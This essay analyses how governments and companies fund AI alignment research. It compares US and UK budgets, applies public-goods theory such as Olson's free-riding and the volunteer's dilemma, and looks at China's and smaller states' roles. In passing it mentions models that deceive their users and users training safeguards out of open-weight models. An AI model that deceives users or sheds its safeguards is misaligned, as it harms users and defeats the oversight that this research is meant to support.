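The United States also has a strategic stake, because its armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI they can trust. Since the same methods could help a rival, this stake gives the government a reason to fund research, but often not to publish it.

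The United States may also get more for its money because it hosts developers such as OpenAI. Researchers need access to advanced models, and their results reduce the risk only if developers use them. The United States can pass laws that bind OpenAI, whereas Brazil would have to rely on the company's voluntary cooperation. If American involvement made the research twice as effective, the United States would need to spend only half as much for the same cut in risk. That advantage could matter as much as the higher value that American agencies put on a life.

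### Ozone and smallpox

In at least two earlier cases, the benefit to Americans alone seems to have exceeded the cost of a global public good. The economist Barrett, whose classification of public goods AI Impacts used, has written about both.

In the 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the costs and benefits for Americans of cutting CFCs, over the period to 2165.

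| Policy | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts CFCs alone | About $1.4 trillion | About $21 billion |
| Other countries join, under the 1987 Montreal Protocol | About $3.6 trillion | About $21 billion |

Acting alone would have brought Americans about 65 times what it cost them, so the United States passed Olson's test easily. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But the EPA also estimated that the benefit would more than double if other countries took part, so the United States had a strong reason to seek a treaty. It pressed for the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

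Most of the American cost fell on companies and consumers, who had to switch to other chemicals. Congress did not have to fund the $21 billion from the federal budget, as it would for a research programme of that size.

The smallpox case is closer to a spending decision. The United States had its last outbreak in 1949 but kept vaccinating people in case travellers brought the disease back. In the late 1960s, vaccination and related precautions cost the country about $150 million a year. The worldwide campaign that ended smallpox cost about $300 million in total after the World Health Organization stepped it up in 1967. The United States could have paid for the whole campaign and recovered the money in about two years by no longer needing those precautions.

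The United States paid only part of the cost of eradicating smallpox. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid about two-thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and gave large amounts of vaccine. The United States lent experts and funded much of the work in West and Central Africa. The WHO had trouble raising money from rich countries even though eradication offered a good return.

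Smallpox eradication was also a weakest-link good, since the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to stop it. American money could help only if other governments let vaccination teams in and did much of the work. Alignment research needs less help from abroad, so it is easier for one country to fund, although foreign developers still have to use the results.

American officials had much better evidence on CFCs and smallpox than they have on alignment. Scientists could measure how CFCs destroyed ozone, and doctors had used smallpox vaccine for more than a century and a half. Ending smallpox also produced obvious savings, because the government could stop paying for vaccinations. If alignment research prevents a catastrophe, no existing budget will shrink, and officials may never know that the research had prevented one.

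## What the United States and other governments have spent

The British government spends several times as much as the American government on its main centre for testing AI models, and its publicly known spending on alignment research is also larger. Under Olson's theory, the United States should spend more, because its economy is more than seven times the size of Britain's and most frontier developers are American.

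Many published comparisons of government spending combine testing with alignment research, which makes the gap between countries hard to interpret. A tester might find out whether a model deceives its users, while an alignment researcher looks for a way to train one that doesn't. The two overlap because researchers have to test a model to know whether the training method worked. But a government could test every model on the market without funding any new training methods.

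### Public spending by country

The amounts below cover different years and periods, so adding them would be misleading. A dash means no comparable figure is available, not that the country spends nothing.

| Country | Programme | Alignment research | Model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI | A small part of its budget | $10–15 million a year |
| United States | National Science Foundation | About $20 million planned for 2023–24, partly from a charity | – |
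| United States | DARPA and other defence programmes | – | – |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Part of its budget | $80–90 million a year, including its own research |
| United Kingdom | The Alignment Project | Over £27 million ($36 million) in one round, partly from companies, charities and other governments | None |
| United Kingdom | ARIA | £59 million ($79 million) over several years | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Part of C$50 million over five years | Part of the same sum |
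| European Union | Research grants and the AI Office | About €12 million for one network on trustworthy AI, from 2020 | About €9 million in contracts offered in 2025 |
| China | Universities, state laboratories and others | – | – |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | – | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Part of S$50 million, from 2022 | Part of the same sum |

The largest public programme in the research column is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled on DARPA. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the programme's cost at £59 million. Its aim is to find ways to mathematically guarantee what an AI system will do. Companies are likely to neglect this kind of exploratory research.

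The closest American counterpart is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started in 2023. Its first awards totalled $10.9 million. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, rather than the government.

Several other entries cover much more than alignment. Singapore founded its Digital Trust Centre to work on privacy and other ways of making technology trustworthy, and later made it the country's AI safety institute. The European network also studied fairness and privacy. Canada's C$50 million comes to about US$7 million a year for all of its institute's work.

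China's spending is the most important figure missing from the table because, by the earlier break-even figures, China could gain by paying for a large research programme alone. Its safety research is spread across many institutions, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, mainly links institutions that already existed. Calculating a total would require separating alignment research from much other computer science.

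### How much money CAISSI has

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never established it by law, so a hostile administration could close it fairly easily.

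*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives $15 million. Both figures are right for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Congress provided up to $10 million for that year, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government computer systems. The loan covered two years, so about $5 million of it counts towards the $15 million figure.

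The $10 million is the better guide to what Congress has been willing to pay. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that since 2024 the fund behind the loan has generally required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment. The loan's two years are now over, so unless another source has replaced it, the centre has less money than it did last year.

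The estimates of UK AISI's budget are similar, although they start from different figures for CAISI's. The Associated Press describes CAISI's budget as about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the $15 million figure for CAISI and puts the British budget at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

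The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre, estimated how many people each would take, and assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It then added support staff, computing and outside contracts. A smaller centre that only ran basic tests and wrote basic standards would cost $26 million.

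Very little of the $84 million would pay for alignment research. The four main jobs cost $52 million:

- developing tests and standards, $24.6 million
- running the tests and monitoring the field, $13.7 million
- sharing findings and working with industry and foreign bodies, $10.2 million
- bringing AI experts into government, $3.5 million

The rest goes mostly on management, support staff and running costs. The Institute for Progress budgets about $7 million for outside contracts and grants, which is 10% of the cost of staff and overheads. So Congress could give the centre the full recommended budget and still not fund alignment research on Britain's scale.

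The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for an enlarged centre that would fund research on alignment and control as well as test models. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Much of the setup money would go on secure computers, because a foreign government might try to steal the models the centre was examining.

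CAISI has problems besides money. Transformer reports that the administration dismissed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April 2026, partly because it disliked Anthropic. The centre still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But officials largely bypassed it when they decided to block and then release new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

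### Spending relative to the size of the country

The funding gap between the two testing centres looks much larger when adjusted for country size. The table uses $15 million for CAISI, $85 million for UK AISI, and rounded figures for each economy and government.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget of the testing centre | $15 million | $85 million |
| GDP | $30 trillion | $4 trillion |
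| Budget per $1 million of GDP | $0.50 | $21 |
| Government spending | $7 trillion (federal) | $1.7 trillion (all public spending) |
| Budget per $1 million of government spending | $2 | $50 |

To match Britain's effort relative to GDP, the United States would have to spend about $640 million a year on CAISI. To match it relative to government spending, it would need about $350 million, though the Institute for Progress puts this figure at $850 million. That estimate may have left pensions, benefits and debt interest out of British government spending, which would overstate the British institute's share of the budget. If so, $350 million is the fairer figure, because American federal spending includes all three.

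As a share of GDP, ARIA's £59 million research programme is roughly equivalent to $590 million in the United States, nearly 30 times what the NSF planned for its programme. Neither government spends anywhere near the 1% of GDP that Jones recommended. CAISI's $15 million is one twenty-thousandth of 1% of American GDP.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research anywhere in the world. By February 2026, its funding had grown from £15 million to more than £27 million, and it had awarded its first grants to some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some researchers also received computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

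American companies helped pay for it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed.

The funders listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also include Canadian and Australian public bodies and American charities such as Schmidt Sciences, but no US government agency. OpenAI's gift was worth about $7.5 million, three-quarters of what Congress gave CAISI for a year.

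In Olson's simple model, a small country does nothing once a large one has paid. Here a medium-sized country went first, and its money seems to have attracted more from others, much as Heutel found that government grants attracted private donations. Without the project, the companies might have spent just as much on alignment, but probably less of it on outside researchers.

Britain may not continue this funding. In February the government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the project's website now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

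American charities were funding alignment research before either government did much. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That was more than Congress gave CAISI in 2026.

### What American companies spend

Frontier developers don't publish their alignment budgets, so any total is an estimate. If 5% of Anthropic's computing bill goes to safety research, as Gan assumes, the company is spending about $890 million a year on that research at the rate of its bill for the first half of 2026. If the share is 1%, it is spending about $180 million.

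If OpenAI and Google each spend as much on computing as Anthropic does, the three companies together spend between $530 million and $2.7 billion a year on computing for safety research. If each company also employed 100 alignment researchers at $1 million a year each, including shares, the total would be between $830 million and $3 billion.

Some of this money would go to work that isn't alignment, such as stopping people from using a model to write malware. A reasonable guess for alignment itself is about $1 billion a year, but that could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. Even the low end would be several times the budget of UK AISI and more than 20 times that of CAISI.

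Companies also bear costs that would not appear in a research budget. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). For a company with Anthropic's revenue, such a delay could cost more than a year of alignment research.

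### Does Olson's prediction fail?

If company spending counts, the United States probably spends more on alignment than all other countries combined. This seems to fit Olson's theory that the largest beneficiary pays the most, although OpenAI and Anthropic pay the American share instead of Congress.

But the companies' research can't explain why the US government spends less than the British government, because British officials can read OpenAI's papers as easily as American officials can. If that research relieved the US government of the need to pay, it should have relieved the British government too, especially since Britain has a smaller stake in the result. The companies also keep some of their methods secret and choose projects with their own products in mind. Their spending shows that alignment is worth something to them, but it doesn't show that the United States has weighed its national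 stake and decided to pay.

American money for alignment may also sit in budgets that aren't labelled as alignment, most likely at DARPA. Besides its earlier work on AI that explains its decisions, DARPA began In the Moment in 2022, a programme that studies how to match a computer's decisions to those of trusted people when there is no agreed right answer, such as when choosing which wounded soldiers to treat first. A later programme, AI Quantified, looks for mathematical guarantees about when an AI system will work. The AI Action Plan also recommended a DARPA programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

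A single medium-sized DARPA project could change the comparison. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of one at $84 million, slightly more than ARIA's entire programme. The armed forces and intelligence agencies may also pay for secret research, but the results might never reach other countries, so this spending would be weak evidence that the United States will supply a public good.

The civilian science budget is less promising. Some ordinary NSF grants to computer scientists probably support alignment research without labeling it as such, but the same is true of British research grants. The president requested only $4.0 billion for the NSF for 2027, down from about $8.8 billion in each of the 2025 and 2026 budgets (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). House appropriators proposed a smaller cut of 31% across several science agencies,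 including the NSF.

The remaining explanation is that Olson's prediction fails for governments in this case. A defender of the theory could reply that the "great" member is the one that values the good most, and that British officials may value alignment more than American officials do. But if spending is the only evidence of how much they value it, the theory would fit any pattern of spending.

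The joint product model from the NATO studies explains this spending better. UK AISI brings Britain private benefits as well as public ones, including early access to American models and influence over companies it can't easily regulate. The US government has less need to pay for either, because it can pass laws that bind those companies. The model explains Britain's testing budget better than its research grants, because the grants go to several countries and produce results anyone can use.

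The United States also benefits from British work, and on testing, at least, it is the free-rider. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. British taxpayers funded UK AISI's testing, which made American users safer.

American companies probably make the United States the largest spender on alignment, but Congress has not funded it as much as Olson's theory predicts for the largest member of a group. Known civilian budgets are too small to change that conclusion, though a large defence programme could.

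### What has changed since mid-2026

Members of Congress have proposed giving CAISI much more money. Their bills would mostly authorise spending, which sets an amount Congress may provide. The centre would receive none of that money until Congress also appropriated it in an annual budget.

| Proposal | Amount for CAISSI | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | Congress was still working on the 2027 budget in November |
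| Great American AI Act, June draft | $100 million a year, 2027–29 | Sponsors did not introduce it in that form |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | A House committee approved it unanimously in June |

The $100 million figure comes from a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The centre would write voluntary standards, test AI systems and monitor progress in the field, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also oversee a new system of private auditors for AI companies. The draft included some separate research grants and prizes, but most of the centre's new money would probably go to testing and oversight.

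Obernolte also proposed raising the second bill's $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him calling the lower amount "insufficient". The committee's chairman agreed the amount should rise. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a ceiling set by House appropriators, so the figure does not show how much the committee thought the centre should have.

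The bills of November and December concentrate on regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most important:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft released on 2 December, would put government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. It would also let CAISSI limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities.
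- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a government licence before a company released an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, would rely on independent auditors and set no binding federal safety standards.

Their comparison mentions no fund for alignment research in any of the three. Another November bill, the American AI Security Act, also provides for testing, by having the National Security Agency review models before release. The clearest proposal for research grants is an earlier House bill, introduced in December 2025, that would direct the National Academy of Sciences to fund research on safe AI. AIP's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* lists no co-sponsors for the bill, which will expire when the current Congress ends in January.

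Regulation could still increase spending on alignment. If a company can't release a model until it meets a safety standard, it has a strong reason to pay for research that would help it do so. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some harm their models cause to outsiders. Either rule would put the cost on companies instead of the federal budget, as the limits on CFCs did. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

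The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). So far, though, the incoming majority has promised mainly investigations and oversight.

The US government can spend large sums on AI when it chooses to. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research in fields such as medicine, energy and nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the White House announced that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission, according to MeriTalk. That is more than 300 times CAISSI's annual budget, and it would cover the first six months of the $100 billion, ten-year alignment programme in the earlier break-even calculation.

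The comparison is a little unfair, because the $5 billion may cover several years and include money that agencies already had. But even a single Genesis grant could exceed what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. In March the Department of Energy offered $293 million for Genesis projects, with the larger awards worth $6–15 million over three years.

The Genesis Mission also has advantages that alignment research lacks. Its backers can promise new medicines and a better electricity grid, and they present it as part of a competition with China.

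The Defense Department's plans are larger still. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for 2027 to build government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. One per cent of that request would fund the Institute for Progress's fully equipped CAISSI five times over.

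## How much free-riding by other countries matters

A country can free-ride on alignment by leaving others to pay for the research, or by letting its own developers ignore the results and benefit from other developers' caution. American governments have mostly complained about other countries not paying their share, as they did over NATO and the World Health Organization. For alignment, ignoring the results is probably more dangerous, because another country can pay a free-rider's share of the research but can't train the free-rider's models for it.

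### What kind of good each part is

AI Impacts treated the technical side of AI safety as a single-best-effort good, meaning one whose supply depends on the best single contribution. This fits a finished method. Once an American laboratory has published a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the world loses only some protection against a flaw in that method if Japan doesn't fund a worse one.

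The search for a method is closer to a summation good, because nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose there are ten promising approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of success. If the United States funds six and other countries fund four, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the other countries fund none, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

The United States could fund the missing four approaches itself. But the first approach adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success and the tenth adds only about 4, so a government that counts only its own gains might stop before funding them all. Real approaches also tend to share assumptions and fail together, which makes the last few worth even less.

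Using a method is closer to a weakest-link good, because one developer's unsafe model can harm everybody. Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety as a whole in a similar way. They class advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as a single-best-effort good. They class basic safety measures and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because countries need them wherever anyone develops or uses AI.

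### When a developer doesn't use the method

Suppose six developers train equally powerful models, and a published method cuts any one model's chance of causing a disaster to 0.2%. The table shows the chance that at least one of the six models causes a disaster, if their failures are independent.

| Risk from each model trained without the method | All six use it | Five use it | Nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
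| 2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 90.1% | Almost 100% |

If a model trained without the alignment method is 90% likely to cause a disaster, one developer that doesn't use the method eliminates nearly all the benefit of the others using it, so its use is almost a pure weakest-link good. If the probability is 2%, each developer that adopts the method reduces the risk by roughly the same amount, so its use is more like a summation good. People who think unaligned AI is only slightly dangerous therefore have less reason to worry about a single holdout.

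The sixth developer's home country may have paid for half the research or for none of it, and the figures would be the same.

A developer might ignore a published method because it costs money, slows training or makes the product less appealing. The developer may also lack staff who understand the method, or the method may not suit its models. According to the research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research won't by itself get developers to use such methods, unless it makes them cheaper or easier to use.

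There may also be little time. Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on servers its developer controls. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with.

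Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. The Singapore agenda puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model, and researchers need a year to find a way to control it. If downloadable models gain the same ability four months later, people could download them for eight months before researchers find that method. If they gain it nine months later, that period would shrink to three months, but in either case nobody could recall the copies people had already made.

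Open weights also increase the number of people who have to be careful. After a company aligns a model and releases it, a user can train the safeguards out. If researchers found safeguards that survived such tampering, safety would depend on a handful of companies using them instead of on every user. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove, but it mainly prevents misuse.

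Even a country without frontier developers can become the weakest link. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. A small state with cheap electricity and no safety requirements might attract such a developer. Poorer countries may also resist safety rules that seem likely to slow their development, as many did in climate negotiations. They may also need money or technical help to apply the rules.

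### When one country's dollar replaces another's

The amount of research lost when a country refuses to pay depends on how other countries respond. In 1983 Peter Warr showed that moving income from one contributor to another can leave the total supply of a public good unchanged, because the recipient gives more and the other contributor gives less by the same amount. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised this neutrality result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

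A short proof appears in a review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Let G be the total amount of research, wᵢ the income of country i and gᵢ its contribution. The country's resources are in effect its own income plus what the others contribute, wᵢ + G − gᵢ. Let hᵢ(G) be the resources at which it would choose a total of exactly G. Every contributor is getting the total it would choose, so

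wᵢ + G − gᵢ = hᵢ(G).

Adding this up over all n contributors gives

(total income) + (n − 1)G = h₁(G) + h₂(G) + … + hₙ(G).

Only the contributors' total income appears in this equation. Moving money between them therefore doesn't change G, as long as they all remain contributors.

For example, suppose two countries each want total research spending to equal half the sum of its own budget and the other's research spending. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

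| Situation | Larger country's budget | Smaller country's budget | Larger country pays | Smaller country pays | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| The larger country gives the smaller one $5 billion | 55 | 50 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| The smaller country instead gives the larger one $20 billion | 80 | 25 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The $5 billion gift changes who pays but not how much research there is. The $20 billion gift also changes the total, because the smaller country cuts its spending to zero and can't cut any further.

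A compulsory payment can be just as ineffective as the $5 billion gift. If a treaty required the smaller country to pay $5 billion toward research at the start, that country would cut its voluntary spending from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the total would stay at $35 billion.

Making a complete free-rider pay works better. In the last row of the table, the smaller country pays nothing. If a treaty made it pay $4 billion, the larger country would cut its own spending from $40 billion to $38 billion, and total spending would rise by $2 billion, to $42 billion.

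In the worked example from Olson's theory, the larger country wanted a fixed amount of research however rich it was, so if the other country had contributed, the larger one would have cut its own spending by the same amount. Whether the larger country would cut its spending by all or only part of the contribution, free-riding reduces research by less than the missing contribution. It mainly hurts the larger country's taxpayers, who pay more than they otherwise would.

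Neutrality describes the current American federal budget poorly, because Congress spends so little on alignment that British grants can displace almost no federal spending. Nearly all of the British money therefore adds to total alignment funding, unless it has discouraged Congress from starting a programme of its own.

The result can also fail among countries that do contribute:

- If countries take into account how their contributions change the prices of other goods, neutrality can fail even when the countries are identical, according to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*.
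- If countries don't know one another's circumstances, a contribution may displace more or less than its own value. Barbieri and Malueg show that either can happen when contributors have private information.
- If money from different countries buys different things, it can't replace other money exactly. A British grant for an approach that no American agency likes doesn't save the United States anything.

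Free-riders can sometimes gain by paying the country that does the research. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which two people who contribute nothing each give a dollar to a third who does contribute. In the example above, a country that pays for everything spends half of any extra income on research. If ten free-riders each gave it $1 billion, it would do $5 billion more research. Each free-rider would gain if that research was worth more than $1 billion to it. They would have to act together, though, because a single $1 billion gift would add only $500 million of research.

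The United States could also offer other countries matching grants. Faias and colleagues report that when everyone already contributes, small matching grants always leave everyone better off. A matching grant covers part of the cost of any research a country adds, which gives that country a reason to fund more. The United States might therefore achieve more by offering to add 20 cents to every foreign dollar spent on alignment than by demanding a fixed payment.

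### If several countries could each pay alone

By the earlier break-even figures, the United States, the European Union and China might each gain by paying for a large research programme alone, but each might then wait for the others to pay. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied this problem in a game where one person's action is enough to benefit everybody. He linked it to John Darley and Bibb Latané's psychological research on bystanders, who may be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

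Suppose N countries could each pay K for research that is worth U to each of them. A country that pays gets U − K. A country that doesn't pay gets U if another country pays, and nothing otherwise.

If the countries are identical and can't coordinate, each may pay with some probability. Let q be the probability that a country holds back. For a country to be willing to do either, paying and waiting must be worth the same on average:

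U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)).

Let c be the ratio of cost to benefit, K/U. Then q^(N−1) = c, so q = c^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N hold back is q^N, or

c^(N/(N−1)).

| Number of countries | Chance that each holds back, if c = 0.1 | Chance that nobody pays, if c = 0.1 | Chance that nobody pays, if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 42% |
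| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 46% |

Adding countries that could pay makes it more likely that nobody does, but the chance never exceeds c. If the research is worth ten times its cost, that chance is at most 10%. Duplication is more common. With five countries and c = 0.1, an average of 2.2 pay for research that only one needed to fund. Each country's average gain is U − K, the same as if it had paid for certain, so the chance to free-ride gains it nothing.

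Collecting offers from willing countries and then choosing one to pay would not be enough. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that when players volunteer anonymously and only one has to act, the chance that nobody acts still rises with the number of players.

When two countries have different stakes, as real countries do, the same theory gives the odd result that the one with more to gain is less likely to pay. If $100 billion of research cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth about $340 billion to the United States and $140 billion to China, using the earlier values for a life. The cost would be 29% of the benefit for the United States and 71% for China. If these were the only two countries, each would have to hold back with a probability equal to the other's ratio of cost to benefit, since otherwise the other would have a definite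 reason to pay or to wait. The United States would therefore hold back 71% of the time and China 29%.

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, doubted that people behave as the theory predicts. He gave the example of three bystanders watching someone drown when only one of them can swim. In theory, the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

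He tested the theory on 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the decisions of the 301 who understood the game. Each student decided whether to pay for a benefit of 100 points, worth 10 German marks, knowing what it would cost them and their partner. The results for pairs were as follows.

| Player's cost | Partner's cost | Predicted share who refuse to pay | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 39% |
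| 50 | 40 | 40% | 55% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |

When costs differed, the player with the lower cost usually paid and the other usually didn't. This fits the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't communicate settle on whichever outcome stands out. If everyone can see that one player can pay most easily, everyone expects that player to pay, and that player knows nobody else will. The United States stands out in this way on alignment because it has a very large stake, most of the leading developers and plenty of money.

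The evidence from larger groups is weaker. In groups of five where paying cost one player 40 and the others 50, 70% of the players with the lower cost refused to pay, compared with 44% of the others. The difference in cost may have been too small to make one player the obvious one to pay, and Diekmann didn't test a larger difference in groups of five. America's advantage might likewise matter less if Europe, China and others could all afford the research.

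Unlike the students, governments can also talk to each other first. Diekmann found that the original game has a definitive solution only if the players can communicate freely. Governments can also watch each other's budgets and start paying later if nobody else has, though the research may then come too late. And one payment doesn't settle the matter for alignment the way it does in the game, because a country can always fund more or less research.

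If the United States announced that it wouldn't pay, it would no longer be the obvious payer, and other countries would have to work out who would pay instead. Blomquist and colleagues see a similar danger in calling AI safety a global public good. The phrase may suggest that safety is everybody's job, which could make the leading companies and governments feel less responsible for it.

### What smaller states add

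A country the size of Singapore can't pay for much of a $100 billion programme, but it can contribute things the United States can't easily buy, such as skilled people. Blomquist and colleagues point out that researchers can't be in two places at once, even though the safety knowledge they produce can spread freely. If Britain and the United States compete for the same few hundred alignment researchers, much of their extra money may go into higher salaries. A small state adds more if it trains new researchers or employs people who can't or don't want to move to California.

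Smaller states can also check other countries' work. If American reviewers and a separate Canadian team each miss a serious flaw in a method 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. The gain is smaller if the Canadians use the same tests and trained at the same universities, but larger if the American reviewers work for the company that developed the method and have a reason to overlook its problems.

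A neutral country may also be easier for a rival to trust. China is unlikely to accept an American agency's word that an American model is safe, or to let that agency inspect a Chinese one. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries that have advanced AI but are not part of the rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs". They add that the countries with the most advanced AI are currently competing with each other, so the countries best placed to mediate may have the least access to frontier models.

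The Singapore meeting shows that a neutral host can bring Chinese and Western researchers together. Its steering committee included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, Berkeley and Montreal. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the agenda, as did staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The list of contributors shows no one employed by a US government agency.

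The agenda doesn't oblige any company to act on it, and agreeing on research priorities is much easier than sharing methods. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing methods through trusted intermediaries, under rules that keep sensitive technical details private. For example, an institute in a neutral country could examine an American method in full and tell Chinese developers only what they need to use it.

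Smaller countries can use their own laws to encourage developers to adopt safety methods. Blomquist and colleagues note that rules on aviation, nuclear power and food safety often began in individual countries or regions before becoming international standards. South Korea could require AI sold to its hospitals to pass certain alignment tests. A developer might then find it simpler to meet the requirement everywhere than to train a separate model for South Korea. It might instead decide that South Korea was too small a market to bother with, so a group of countries with the same rule would have a better chance of influencing developers.

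### China as a payer and a developer

China may also have a large enough stake to justify funding a big programme alone. If the United States refused to pay, China would be one of the few countries that could fund the work instead.

Chinese funding would help even if the United States also paid. In the search example, the chance of success would rise from 47% to 65% if China funded four approaches that nobody would otherwise fund. American developers could check a published Chinese method before using it, so they wouldn't have to trust the Chinese government. But China might keep its best results secret for the same reasons the United States might.

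China's role as a developer matters more. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on a combined scale of capability, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). If Moonshot left out an important alignment method, its model could still spread to users in every country, including the United States.

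China has its own reasons to use alignment methods. An accident with a Chinese model could easily hurt Chinese people first, and a government that wants tight control over information doesn't want AI that ignores instructions. These reasons are strongest for methods that take little time or money. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would find it much harder to accept a method that delayed each new model by three months.

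A treaty could require every developer to take precautions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of these models and could order a developer to stop if the risks were unacceptable.

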